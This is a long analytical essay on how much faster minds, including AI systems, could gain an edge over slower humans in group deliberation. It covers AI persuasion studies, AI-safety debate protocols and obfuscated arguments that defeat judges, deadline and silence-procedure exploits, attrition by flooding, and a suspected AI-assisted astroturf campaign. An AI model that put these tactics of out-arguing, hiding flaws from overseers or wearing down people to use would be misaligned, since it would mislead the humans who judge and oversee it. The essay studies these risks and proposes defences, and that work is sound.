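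In a second set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts, analysing 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who spent about eight paid hours researching the issues and earned bonuses for success. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and took less than a second.

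The researchers then made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write messages of roughly human length. Its lead over the debaters, who had meanwhile trained against it for about eight hours, fell from 4.1 points to zero. These limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims for 75 per cent. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied.

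Neither set of experiments tests reply speed on its own. The cap changed speed and length together, and the results on claims suggest that length mattered more. An experiment could separate them by having one AI send long messages after 90 seconds and another send short ones immediately. Picking the best of 12 or 20 replies was the closest test of extra thinking time, but it gave the model more attempts rather than longer reasoning. The chat platform also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited, which a slow member of a written deliberation could do.

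A much faster AI might not have done much better in these conversations. Over six or seven turns, the AI's 294-word replies added up to about 1,900 words. Reading them would take nearly eight minutes, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The number of claims per message has still risen. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) counted 2.0 checkable claims per message in 1,500 conversations, 2.9 times the 2025 figure, probably because the model was newer. But once a reader has no time for more claims, extra speed can help only by improving the claims.

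Delaying a decision would also weaken the effect. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A group that voted a year after a debate, rather than straight after it, would feel little of the effect unless the persuader kept coming back.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that free speech needs adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires and corporations. The capped AI result suggests that limiting message length and pace could remove a large persuasive lead. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* points to a milder measure, since telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. However, people heard only one side in all these conversations.

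### Rules for a listener with little time

In *Debates and Decisions*, the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) treat a debate as a way for an uninformed listener to learn from two informed debaters who want opposite decisions. They ask which rules make the listener most likely to reach the right conclusion when the debate has to be short.

Suppose five considerations bear on a decision, and the right decision is the one that most of them support. Two debaters know which side each consideration supports, but the listener does not. The first debater cites one consideration in their own favour, the second answers with one in theirs, and neither can lie about them. Each of the five can support either side, so there are 32 possible cases.

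If the listener sides with the second speaker whenever that speaker has any reply, the second speaker wins every case except the one in which all five considerations support the first speaker, so the listener is wrong in 15 of 32 cases. The listener does much better by announcing in advance which replies will count.

| If the first speaker cites | The second speaker wins only by citing |
|---|---|
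| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Under this rule the listener is wrong in only three cases. The first speaker wrongly wins when only considerations 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, favour them, and wrongly loses when only 1, 3 and 5 do. Speed helps neither debater, because both already know the facts and each may say only one thing. Always having a reply helps a debater a great deal under the careless rule, but much less under this one.

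In real arguments, nobody can list the admissible replies beforehand, but listeners still judge whether a reply answers the objection. Glazer and Rubinstein study why some counterarguments are stronger than others when one side speaks first and the other responds, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*. A slow member who asks whether a reply answers the objection reduces the advantage of a participant who always has something to say.

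### How a slow judge can settle a fast dispute

Irving and colleagues wanted people to be able to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check. They proposed having two equally strong systems argue against each other before a human judge. Because each system tries to win, it has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

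Their main example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, but Bob knows that there are six. At each step, Alice must split the disputed range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

| Alice's counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|
| 1–8 has four, 9–16 has three | 9–16 |
| 9–12 has two, 13–16 has one | 9–12 |
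| 9–10 has one, 11–12 has one | 9–10 |
| 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the number Alice gave before, and that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts have to add up to seven, so at every step her count for at least one half is wrong. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate would take only 20 steps, and the judge would still test a single number at the end.

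Irving and colleagues show that, in theory, a judge with modest computing power who listens to two perfect debaters can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an extremely long time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge also needs to read very little of the transcript, because the number of bits to read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the question.

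In a small experiment, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal single pixels to a third program, the judge. The judge was right 59 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels and 89 per cent when the debaters chose the six. Accuracy was only 74 per cent when the lying program did not have to name a false digit at the start and could adapt its lie during the game. Similarly, a fast participant that can adjust its position after every objection would be harder to catch than one whose commitments are on record.

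A slow participant can judge such a debate but usually cannot take Bob's part, because Bob needs the correct count for each half to know which one to dispute. Irving and colleagues say that the debaters must be roughly matched in strength, because a much stronger one may be able to lie in ways the other cannot refute. The slow members of a deliberation would therefore need a fast participant on their side.

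### Flaws that neither side can find

Even an equally fast opponent may be unable to refute a bad argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion and neither side can find the flaw. Human debaters had produced such arguments about physics questions.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two primes. A quick test shows both of them that the number is not prime, but finding its factors could take longer than the age of the universe. Alice claims it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says none of them contains a factor. Bob knows at least one of these statements is false, but he cannot say which without finding a factor. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it again.

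Alice then tells the judge that every step is sound, and Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater could make Bob's claim about a long, correct argument. Random checks would probably miss a single false step, just as they would miss a single damaging clause in a long text.

Making the honest side faster barely changes this. If each added digit doubles the work of finding the flaw, becoming a thousand times faster lets Bob handle only about ten more digits, which Alice can add in a moment. The gap between making a claim and refuting it was a factor of 60 in the survey example, but here it has no limit.

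### Two ways to protect the honest side

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on its length. In the proof, the participants can question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent.

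The honest debater still needs time to go through the argument. If it has a million steps and each takes a minute, a slow Bob needs almost two years of nonstop work, and a fast one needs 17 hours. The method also covers only conclusions that somebody can support with a written argument that a patient person could check from beginning to end.

People's judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version that uses probabilities. In their example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out one study as flawed. It must predict what share of people would agree, say three-quarters. If the opposing AI objects, human raters judge that study, and the first AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction. The number of human judgements stays small only if slight errors in these predictions cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion.

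The full argument would often be too long for anyone to write out. For such cases, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true. Alice chooses which subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns points in proportion to his error.

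Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true part, where Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten further parts in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one percentage point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument that works only because nobody can find its flaw.

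The proof guarantees that an honest Bob can do this with computing effort comparable to Alice's. The upper limit on his effort grows with q, the number of parts at each step, because it contains the factor q × 8^q, which is 128 for two parts and about 164,000 for five. He may need much less effort than this, but the proof doesn't guarantee that he can do it if he runs a thousand times slower than Alice.

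An honest Alice also has to find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If two-thirds of all studies show that a drug works, the majority survives even if a sixth of all studies turn out to be flawed. A long proof that fails if any one step fails is much less stable. If Alice has only unstable arguments, the procedure rejects them even when her conclusion is true. Even specialists find stability hard to define correctly. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition.

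### Tests of debate with real judges

Experiments give the theory modest support. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read material from an AI model and chose again. In the debates, two copies of the same model argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

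Judges' accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate. When a single AI argued for one statement and the judge could question it, accuracy did not improve (51 per cent before, 49 per cent after). An opponent therefore seems to help judges in a way that asking questions does not. Still, 42 per cent of judges chose the wrong statement after hearing both sides, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

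Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 46 to 65 per cent. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges hold a discussion. When the judges on a panel were all alike, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels, the opposite happened.

Other experiments suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues note that debate has worked well when only the debaters could read the source text, but has not consistently beaten asking the judge directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit in fields where answers are verifiable, and notes that earlier tests in mathematics, coding and logic found smaller gains. A fast participant differs from a slow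 one mainly in how long it has thought, so those smaller gains may be the better guide to debates with fast participants. The opponents in all these experiments were equally fast, so the results do not show how a slow debater would fare against a fast one.

### Moral questions

Truth can offset an advantage in speed when another fast mind wants the opposite result, the dispute breaks down into steps that a slow person can check, and a judge's ruling ends it. Deliberation about values only partly meets these conditions.

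Fast participants will often disagree, which gives each a reason to expose the others' mistakes. But on some questions they may all want the same thing. If the group is deciding how long slow members should have for reading, every fast participant might prefer a short period, and nobody at their speed would argue for a long one. The slow members could appoint a fast advocate and reward it only for winning their case. They would also need a judge, because otherwise a participant who loses a point can move on to the next, but the judges in a deliberation are usually members with a stake in the result.

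Much of a moral argument breaks down into checkable steps. Suppose a fast participant argues that the group should leave 80 per cent of a resource untouched, because the resource regrows slowly and because people born in a century matter as much as people alive now. An opponent can question the claim about regrowth until the dispute comes down to one measurement. Questioning the claim about future people leads instead to particular cases, such as whether to let 10 people suffer today to spare 20 in a hundred years. The judge can report a reaction to that case but has nothing to check it against.

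The formal theories assume that human judgement gives each question a fixed answer, or an answer with fixed probabilities. But people's moral reactions may depend on how a case is worded and which cases they considered before it, and a fast participant would have years to look for the most favourable wording. Irving and colleagues themselves say that it is easy to doubt whether debate works for complex moral questions, and ask whether an argument can move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They propose testing whether longer debates reduce bias on questions where people's unaided answers tend to be biased.

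A group could instead define the right answer as whatever its members would accept after going through the whole argument, which would give debate a definite target. But two long lines of reasoning might start from the same convictions and reach different conclusions, and members might accept every step of whichever one they followed. A fast participant could explore both in advance and present only the one that reached the conclusion it wanted. There would be no false step for an opponent to point out, so the opponent would have to show members the other line of reasoning before they settled on the first.

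## Reply windows, deadlines and silence taken as consent

Deadlines run on wall-clock time, so a fast participant can do far more thinking before the same deadline than a slow one. A reply window is the wall-clock time a group allows for answering a proposal or an objection. At s = 1,000, a 24-hour window gives a slow participant one day, including a night's sleep, and a fast participant the equivalent of 2.7 years.

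### When a window is too short

Lengthening the window leaves the speed ratio at 1,000, but it changes what slow participants can finish before the window closes.

| Task | Time a slow participant needs | Time a fast participant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line objection | 1 minute | 0.06 seconds |
| Read a 5,000-word draft | 20 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Read 500 pages of earlier decisions | 17 hours | 1 minute |
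| Write a full alternative | 160 hours | 10 minutes |

In 24 hours, a slow participant can read the draft and object to it, but would have to give up a night's sleep to read the earlier decisions and could not write an alternative. A fast participant can do all four tasks in 11 minutes, before the slow one has finished reading the draft. In 30 days, a slow participant working eight hours a day can also do all four. The fast participant then has the equivalent of 82 years, but most of that time adds little to its reply. A window therefore does the most harm when it gives fast participants enough time for the necessary work but slow ones too little.

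Part of that work may involve other people. When the UN Secretariat (2020) considered how long states need before a vote, it listed studying the proposal, consulting other states, getting instructions from the capital and finding out where others stand. A fast delegate who takes instructions from a slow government would need almost as long to do this as a slow delegate.

### The first word and the last

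Suppose a consultation opens at noon on Monday and closes at noon on Tuesday. A fast participant can publish a full alternative by 12:11 on Monday, while the others are still reading. It can then wait until 11:59 on Tuesday, after the others have all posted their comments, and spend nearly 17 subjective hours on a reply that nobody has time to answer. Slow participants can't use this tactic against it, because even if one of them posts with ten seconds left, the fast participant still has almost three subjective hours to respond.

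Online auctions show how strongly a fixed deadline rewards waiting. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Roth and Ockenfels, 2002) compared 240 auctions on eBay with 240 on Amazon. On both sites, bidders could enter a maximum, and the site would then bid for them, only as high as necessary. eBay's auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon's continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid.

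| Auctions whose last bid came in the final five minutes | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 40% | about 3% |
| Antiques | 59% | about 3% |

Some bidders raise their maximum only when somebody outbids them, and a late bid on eBay left them no time to do so. Late bidding also let antiques experts hide what they knew, since others could have inferred from a known expert's early bid that an item was valuable. More experienced bidders bid later on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon, which suggests they had learned to adapt their timing to each site's ending rule. People who choose eBay may differ from those who choose Amazon, but *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) found in controlled experiments that the ending rule alone was enough to produce the difference.

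Waiting was risky for these bidders. Of the late bidders who answered a survey, 86 per cent had at least once started a bid that arrived after the close, and about 90 per cent had sometimes been unable to bid at the end because something else came up. A fast participant would run much less risk, because it could finish with most of the last minute left.

An automatic extension removes most of the reward for waiting until the last moment, and it need not make proceedings much longer. Only 28 of the 240 Amazon auctions ran past their scheduled end. But the extension has to be long enough for the slowest member to do the task. Ten minutes is enough to raise a bid but not to respond to a change in a charter, and a fast participant could do a week's thinking in that time. An extension of three working days after each substantive change would be safer, although a fast participant could then wear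 the others down by making repeated changes. The US government's auctions of radio frequencies instead had rules that stopped bidders from entering only near the end. A group could similarly bar new points from its final round, or collect everyone's closing statements sealed and publish them together.

### Silence as consent

Under a silence procedure, a text takes effect unless somebody objects before a deadline. NATO and several other international bodies use it. When the pandemic stopped meetings in New York, the UN General Assembly's *Procedure for taking decisions of the General Assembly during the coronavirus disease* (2020) let its president circulate draft decisions with a silence period of at least 72 hours. Global Policy Forum (2020) explained that this period was meant to give ambassadors time to consult their governments. For a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human (s =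 1,000), 72 hours would feel like more than eight years.

A state could object by emailing a letter to the president, who could then send the text back for more talks. Any revised draft needed a new silence period, according to IISD's *UN bodies formalize silence procedure for decision making during pandemic*. The Assembly was due to adopt a declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary by this procedure on 24 June 2020. The United Kingdom, writing for six countries, objected to the phrase "shared vision for a common future" because it resembled language used by the Chinese Communist Party. The Hindu's *UN declaration delayed over climate text* reports that the president replaced it with a reference to "the common future of present and coming generations" and set a new deadline. Nobody objected to the new phrase, but one state then raised a concern about a sentence on greenhouse gases. The president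 proposed new wording and, in a letter published by the UN General Assembly (2020), started another silence period that ran until 6 July.

Breaking silence takes a minute and doesn't require winning an argument, so a slow participant who has noticed a problem can do it almost as effectively as a fast one. The danger is that slow participants won't read every proposal. Reading 24 proposals of 5,000 words each would take them a full working day, so a fast participant that circulated 50 a day could expect many to pass unread.

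Slow participants could divide the proposals among themselves and let each reader object for all of them. They could also object to everything they had not read, but a member who objected to dozens of texts a day would soon seem obstructive. UNA-UK's *Statement in response to the UK's position on a resolution*, from a British charity that supports the UN, called the dispute over one phrase a setback and said that it might look trivial to outsiders. The group could remove the need for these objections by reversing the default, so that a text fails unless a majority approves it in writing. Unread proposals would then fail, including some that deserved to pass.

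India's representative argued that silence procedures give all states equal power and that breaking silence is not a veto, according to the United Nations' *For Exceptional Circumstances, General Assembly Adopts Special Decision-Making Procedure*. Whether breaking silence amounts to a veto depends on whether the group has another way to decide. Under the temporary procedure, according to the IISD account, the Assembly had no technical means of voting, so a state that kept objecting could have blocked a text until voting became possible. A letter from the president of the UN General Assembly (2020) shows that an objection stopped a proposal for remote voting in June 2020. Later that year the Assembly adopted a remote-voting procedure over the opposition of China and others.

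That procedure sets a voting period of one hour, according to the UN General Assembly's official record. A fast participant would experience the hour as 42 days, but this matters little if the others have already read the text and know when the hour begins.

### Final texts at short notice

On 12 February 2009, at about 10:30 p.m., negotiators in the US Congress filed the final text of an economic stimulus bill. It had 175,000 words on 1,100 pages, over 60,000 words more than the version that the House of Representatives had passed less than two weeks earlier. The House began its debate 13 hours later. Curry calculates in *Information Control* (2011) that reading the bill at 200 words a minute without a break would have taken 14.5 hours. The House passed it that afternoon, with only seven Democrats voting against it. A mind at s = 1,000 would have read the bill in 52 seconds of clock time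 and had almost 18 months of its own time to decide how to respond before the debate began.

House rules require three calendar days between a committee's report and the debate, but the majority routinely waives them. Curry measured the gap for 275 important bills from 2001 to 2008. While one party controlled both the House and the presidency, bills on subjects the president had stressed waited an average of 39 hours, compared with 260 hours for other bills. One 100-page tax bill waited two minutes. Leaders may have rushed some of these bills because they were urgent, but several people Curry interviewed said leaders also used short notice to prevent scrutiny.

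Leaders could also change a text after members had read it. Before debating a bill, the House votes on a special rule for the debate, and that rule can change the bill's text. About six per cent of special rules did so in the Congress that began in 1989, and about a third in the one that began in 2007. In one committee, members had to submit amendments 24 hours before a meeting but received the draft only 15 hours before it. One office revised its amendment within two hours, and the committee's staff said they didn't have enough time to work through it.

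Curry's *Legislating in the Dark* (2015) argues that members who cannot study a bill rely on what their leaders tell them about it. According to a review in Washington Monthly, the book finds that votes split more along party lines when members have had less time with the text. Because rushed members follow people they trust, a fast participant would gain from short notice only if slow members trusted it or someone who shared its aims. Curry also warns that leaders who use tactics like short notice aggressively can lose that trust.

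Some members told Curry that they had enough time, because committee colleagues specialised in different subjects and knew whom to ask. Slow participants could organise in the same way. They could also use software to mark every change since the last version, and agree to vote against any text they had not had time to check. But Curry, in *To Be Effective Legislators, Members of Congress Need Expert Resources*, calls reading the bill "far from enough", since most members lack the knowledge to see what it would do. A few extra days to read would not give them that knowledge, though a fast participant could acquire it in that time.

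At the UN Security Council, negotiations on renewing a peace operation usually take two to three weeks, and the vote normally comes within 24 hours of the final text. Security Council Report finds that drafters agree in principle that other members need time, but sometimes see a long timetable as a tactical disadvantage because it lets members raise contentious issues. In 2024, China and Russia accused France, the United Kingdom and the United States of imposing artificial deadlines. The International Peace Institute's *Lessons from E10 Engagement* (2022) lists adequate time for consideration among good negotiating practices. The Council's notes on its working methods encourage drafters to allow "reasonably sufficient time" under silence procedures, and recognise that any member may ask for an extension or break silence. Being able to do either helps a slow participant more than the encouragement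 does, because the drafter decides how much time is reasonable.

### First come, first served

Speed matters most where a rule rewards whoever acts first. Suppose sign-up opens for a one-hour session with 20 speaking slots of three minutes each. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react, which a fast participant experiences as more than three minutes. If 20 of the 100 members are fast, they can take all 20 slots before anyone else has pressed a key.

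Similar rules can govern proposals. The Procedure of the UN Security Council notes that, under the Council's Rule 32, draft resolutions take precedence in the order members submit them. Under such a rule, a fast participant could nearly always submit first, or wait when it preferred to be last.

A slow participant can narrow the gap with a simple program that signs them up the moment the list opens. Anyone left off can send a written statement. A better remedy is to keep the list open for a day and then draw the order by lot.

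### Whether the group can reopen the decision

A slow participant who misses a deadline may lose only some time, or may lose for good. If the group can correct its decision later,

loss = daily harm × days until correction + harm that correction cannot undo

Suppose slow participants lose 1,000 a day under a clause that does no lasting damage. If the group reviews and removes it after 30 days, those participants lose 30,000. If nobody can reopen the question for ten years, they lose 3.65 million, so the same short reply window does over 100 times as much harm.

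When a short reply window leads a group to a mistake, the lasting harm can depend on whether the group leaves too much of a resource untouched or too little. Suppose slow participants, given enough time, would have left 45 per cent. If the group leaves 60 per cent, it can release the extra 15 points later, and the only harm is the delay. If it leaves 30 per cent and people use up the rest, no later vote can restore the missing 15 points.

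Even when a group can change a decision after making it, doing so may be much harder than stopping it beforehand. During a silence period at the General Assembly, one email could stop a text. Once a text had passed, a state could submit an explanation of its position for publication within two weeks, according to guidance from the UN General Assembly (2020), but the explanation did not change the text. The UN General Assembly's *Taking note of the resolutions and decisions adopted* (2020) records that when the Assembly met in September, it merely "took note" of what it had adopted since March.

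If reopening a question takes a majority vote, a united bloc of fast members can usually block it unless a large majority of slow members want to reopen it. A right to reopen therefore protects slow members best if using it is as easy as objecting was before the deadline. For example, every decision could be provisional for a month, during which any ten members could suspend it.

When a mandate is about to expire, the Security Council sometimes extends it briefly, without changing its substance, to give itself more time. It did this in March 2026, when it renewed its mission in Afghanistan for three months, according to Security Council Report. Without the extension, members who wanted the mission to continue might have had to accept whatever text was ready.

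Provisional decisions also help with the problem of democracy's slow pace. In Hartmut Rosa's theory of social acceleration, technology, society and daily life change ever faster, and William Scheuerman has written about the consequences for democracy. Van Kersbergen, in *High Speed Society, Slow Motion Democracy*, criticises this work for offering too little evidence, but draws from it the dilemma that governments can either bypass democratic procedures to act quickly or follow them and respond too late. A group with fast members could instead act within a day and let the decision lapse after a month unless slow members had confirmed it.

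This works only for actions the group can reverse. The group could withdraw a temporary spending rule after a month, but it could not recall a spacecraft sent to settle another star if the craft could not turn around. Slow members need their full reading time before the group decides on a launch like that, even if the fast members experience the wait as decades.

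## Wearing down slower participants

Slow participants who have enough time for each reply can still lose by giving up. Answering takes work, and people with jobs and families have limited time for a group's business. A fast participant can keep an argument going until the others run out of that time, without convincing anyone.

### Equal costs, unequal budgets

Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Both sides use up resources by continuing, and the one that stays longer wins. Suppose there are 200 objections, and each takes a participant one subjective hour to answer. A slow participant working eight hours a day needs 25 working days, while one who thinks a thousand times faster needs 12 minutes. The fast participant does the same amount of work but has far more subjective hours available for it.

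exchanges a side can sustain = (clock hours it can spare × running speed) / subjective hours per exchange

Someone who can spare eight hours a day can sustain eight of these exchanges a day at human speed and 8,000 at s = 1,000. A fast participant therefore needs to post only nine objections a day to make a slow opponent fall further behind. Even if each objection took an hour to write at human speed, a participant at s = 1,000 would finish all nine in about 32 seconds.

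Because hardware costs rise roughly in proportion to speed, a fast emulation can afford no more subjective hours of argument than a slow one with the same wealth, although it gets through them sooner. Its speed therefore lets it wear down a slower opponent only if the opponent runs out of clock time before the fast emulation runs out of money.

The slow participant may also concede at the start, in which case an observer would never see anyone getting tired. Suppose both sides know that the slow participant can spare 200 hours and the fast one more than that, and that each thinks winning is worth far more than an hour's work. When the slow participant is down to the last hour, the fast one will certainly stay, since one more hour wins. The slow participant would waste that hour, and does better to stop an hour earlier. The same reasoning applies to the hour before, and so on back to the first,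 so the slow participant concedes at once.

In this model, a participant with 201 hours beats one with 200 as surely as a participant with 200,000 does. A thousandfold lead matters for other reasons. Nobody can doubt who has it, so the slow side can't hope that it has overestimated its opponent and could outlast it. The fast participant can also spread its hours over many opponents. If it works for a third of its time, it has ten times as many working hours a day as 99 slow members combined, even if they divide the work of answering it perfectly.

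A slow participant could offset a faster one's advantage with questions that take one minute to ask and 17 hours to answer, but few questions are like that. An easier defence is to stop answering. Wearing slow participants down works only if silence puts them at a disadvantage, because a rule counts unanswered points as won, an official has a duty to respond, or the audience takes silence for weakness. In those cases, a result that the slow participants would have prevented with more hours counts as control under the equal-time comparison.

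### Working and waiting

After its 12 minutes of work, the fast participant would wait five weeks for the slow one to finish the same task. A mind at s = 1,000 would experience that wait as about 96 years. If the two sides refused each other's text and did nothing until one gave in, the fast side would experience the longer wait and might be expected to tire first.

A fast mind can avoid most of the wait for slower participants by pausing and having a simple program wake it when something happens. An emulation would have to do this, because on Hanson's estimate its useful career would last only 36 days at full speed. Pausing removes the boredom but not any harm the delay does in the outside world, which both sides suffer over the same period of real time.

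All-night negotiations mix work and waiting in the way that best suits a fast participant. The slow members have to stay awake and keep reading new drafts, and by three in the morning they may accept a clause they would have rejected at noon. The fast participant can get eight hours' sleep, as it experiences time, in a 29-second pause.

### Flooding an agency

When a US federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and consider everything it receives. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that this duty lets well-resourced parties control the result by supplying more information than others can process. Such a party "need not convince his opponents of the merits of his case" and only has to wear them down until they give in.

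Wagner calls this information capture. Letters, meetings, technical comments, petitions and threats of litigation raise the cost of keeping up with a rulemaking. Groups with little money then leave, some of them midway, when they can no longer justify the expense to their donors. Without them, the agency has more trouble handling the volume of material, because opponents who know the subject are best placed to point out which details don't matter. The side that remains is well informed and can also sue the agency.

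Information capture can happen even to officials who are determined to resist it, whereas older theories of capture involve officials who hope for a job in the industry they regulate. Wagner thinks information capture can happen even if nobody intends it, because the party with the most resources benefits whenever the process rewards detail.

On this account, the underlying problem is that nobody has to filter what they submit. Appeal courts limit the page count, margins and even font size of a brief, so lawyers must decide what matters before a judge reads it. Agencies set no such limits, and a party that sends 10,000 pages leaves the work of reading them to others.

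Wagner's argument is about money, which buys the hours of lawyers and engineers. With faster minds, the same work would take fewer people. Speed would also remove a natural limit, because a company that wants to produce twice as much technical comment currently has to find and brief twice as many experts.

### Ninety rules on toxic air pollution

In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 rules in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on toxic air pollution from industry, and counted who contacted the agency at each stage.

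| Stage | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal, average per rule | 84 | 0.7 |
| Average share of comments on the proposal | 81% | 4% |
| Share of rules they commented on | 100% | 48% |
| Rules they challenged alone after publication | 9 | 4 |

Industry and the agency also exchanged an average of 86 written communications per rule in response to formal requests for information. The imbalance was greatest while the agency was still deciding what to propose.

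Commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues per rule, and the agency changed the rule in response to 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83 per cent weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. Rules with more industry comments tended to have more weakening changes, with a correlation of 0.56.

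That correlation does not show that volume caused the changes. Wagner and colleagues found that weakening changes also rose with the number of comments from public interest groups, presumably because contentious rules attract more comments from all sides and more changes. They could not reliably tell large changes from small ones, and they assumed that industry had asked for every weakening change. Their coders often disagreed about how to classify changes, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Toxic air rules may also be an extreme case. Wagner and colleagues cite a study by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee of ten rules from each of four agencies, in which business sent 57 per cent of the comments.

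Public interest groups averaged 0.7 contacts per rule before the proposal, so most had never started taking part. This also fits badly with the idea that they kept going until they were exhausted. Many had worked on the timetable for issuing the rules instead of the rules' content. Some may have stayed away because they saw that they could not keep up, as the slow participant does in the model, but the counts cannot distinguish that from a sensible choice to work on something else.

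### Twenty thousand emails in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules to move buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules would have required heat pumps to account for 30 per cent of manufacturers' heater sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036, and would have charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths.

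Most items before the board draw fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times (2025) counted more than 14,000 on this one before the vote, most of them opposed. Public records later showed that more than 20,000 opposing emails had come through a single company, CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. On 6 June the board voted 7 to 5 against the rules and sent them back to a committee.

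The consultant Matt Klink hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. Klink did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a February 2026 Los Angeles Times investigation.

Despite that headline, nobody has established that AI wrote the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Clevinger had earlier described outreach to more than half a million people in the region. If that figure is right, the campaign produced about one email for every 25 people contacted, and ordinary mobilisation could account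 for much of the total.

Several of the emails came from one CiviClick address but appeared under different names, and one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent an email, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of people named as senders who knew nothing about the emails could be from about 15 to 95 per cent.

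The district already suspected the emails because of their language and metadata before it contacted these people, but it did not definitively conclude that AI had generated them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) from the Sierra Club, which had supported the rules.

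It is even harder to tell whether the volume changed the vote. Unnamed insiders at the agency told the Los Angeles Times that it almost certainly had an influence. Klink said in a sponsored article that it "made a massive difference in turning the tide", but a consultant has a strong incentive to say so. The district's spokeswoman could not comment.

The board had other reasons to vote no. The day before the meeting, a federal prosecutor threatened to sue if the rules passed, and some members cited that threat as one reason for their vote, according to LAist. The board argued that the change would cost businesses and households too much (KVCR News' *AQMD rejects rules to phase out gas heaters, appliances* (2025)). Almost 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, by Klink's count. In Orange County's *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), a county supervisor's office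 credited the people who spoke against the rules. Two votes the other way would have reversed the result, so a modest influence could have been enough, but so could the threat of a lawsuit.

The emails also did not visibly exhaust the other side. Supporters came to the meeting with signs, and five members voted for the rules. If the emails had an effect, it was probably because they looked like the views of 20,000 residents. A fast participant who sent 20,000 messages under its own name would still look like one opponent. The case is therefore better evidence about false or borrowed identities than about speed. The checking did resemble attrition, since staff managed to contact fewer than one in a hundred of the apparent senders and learned almost nothing.

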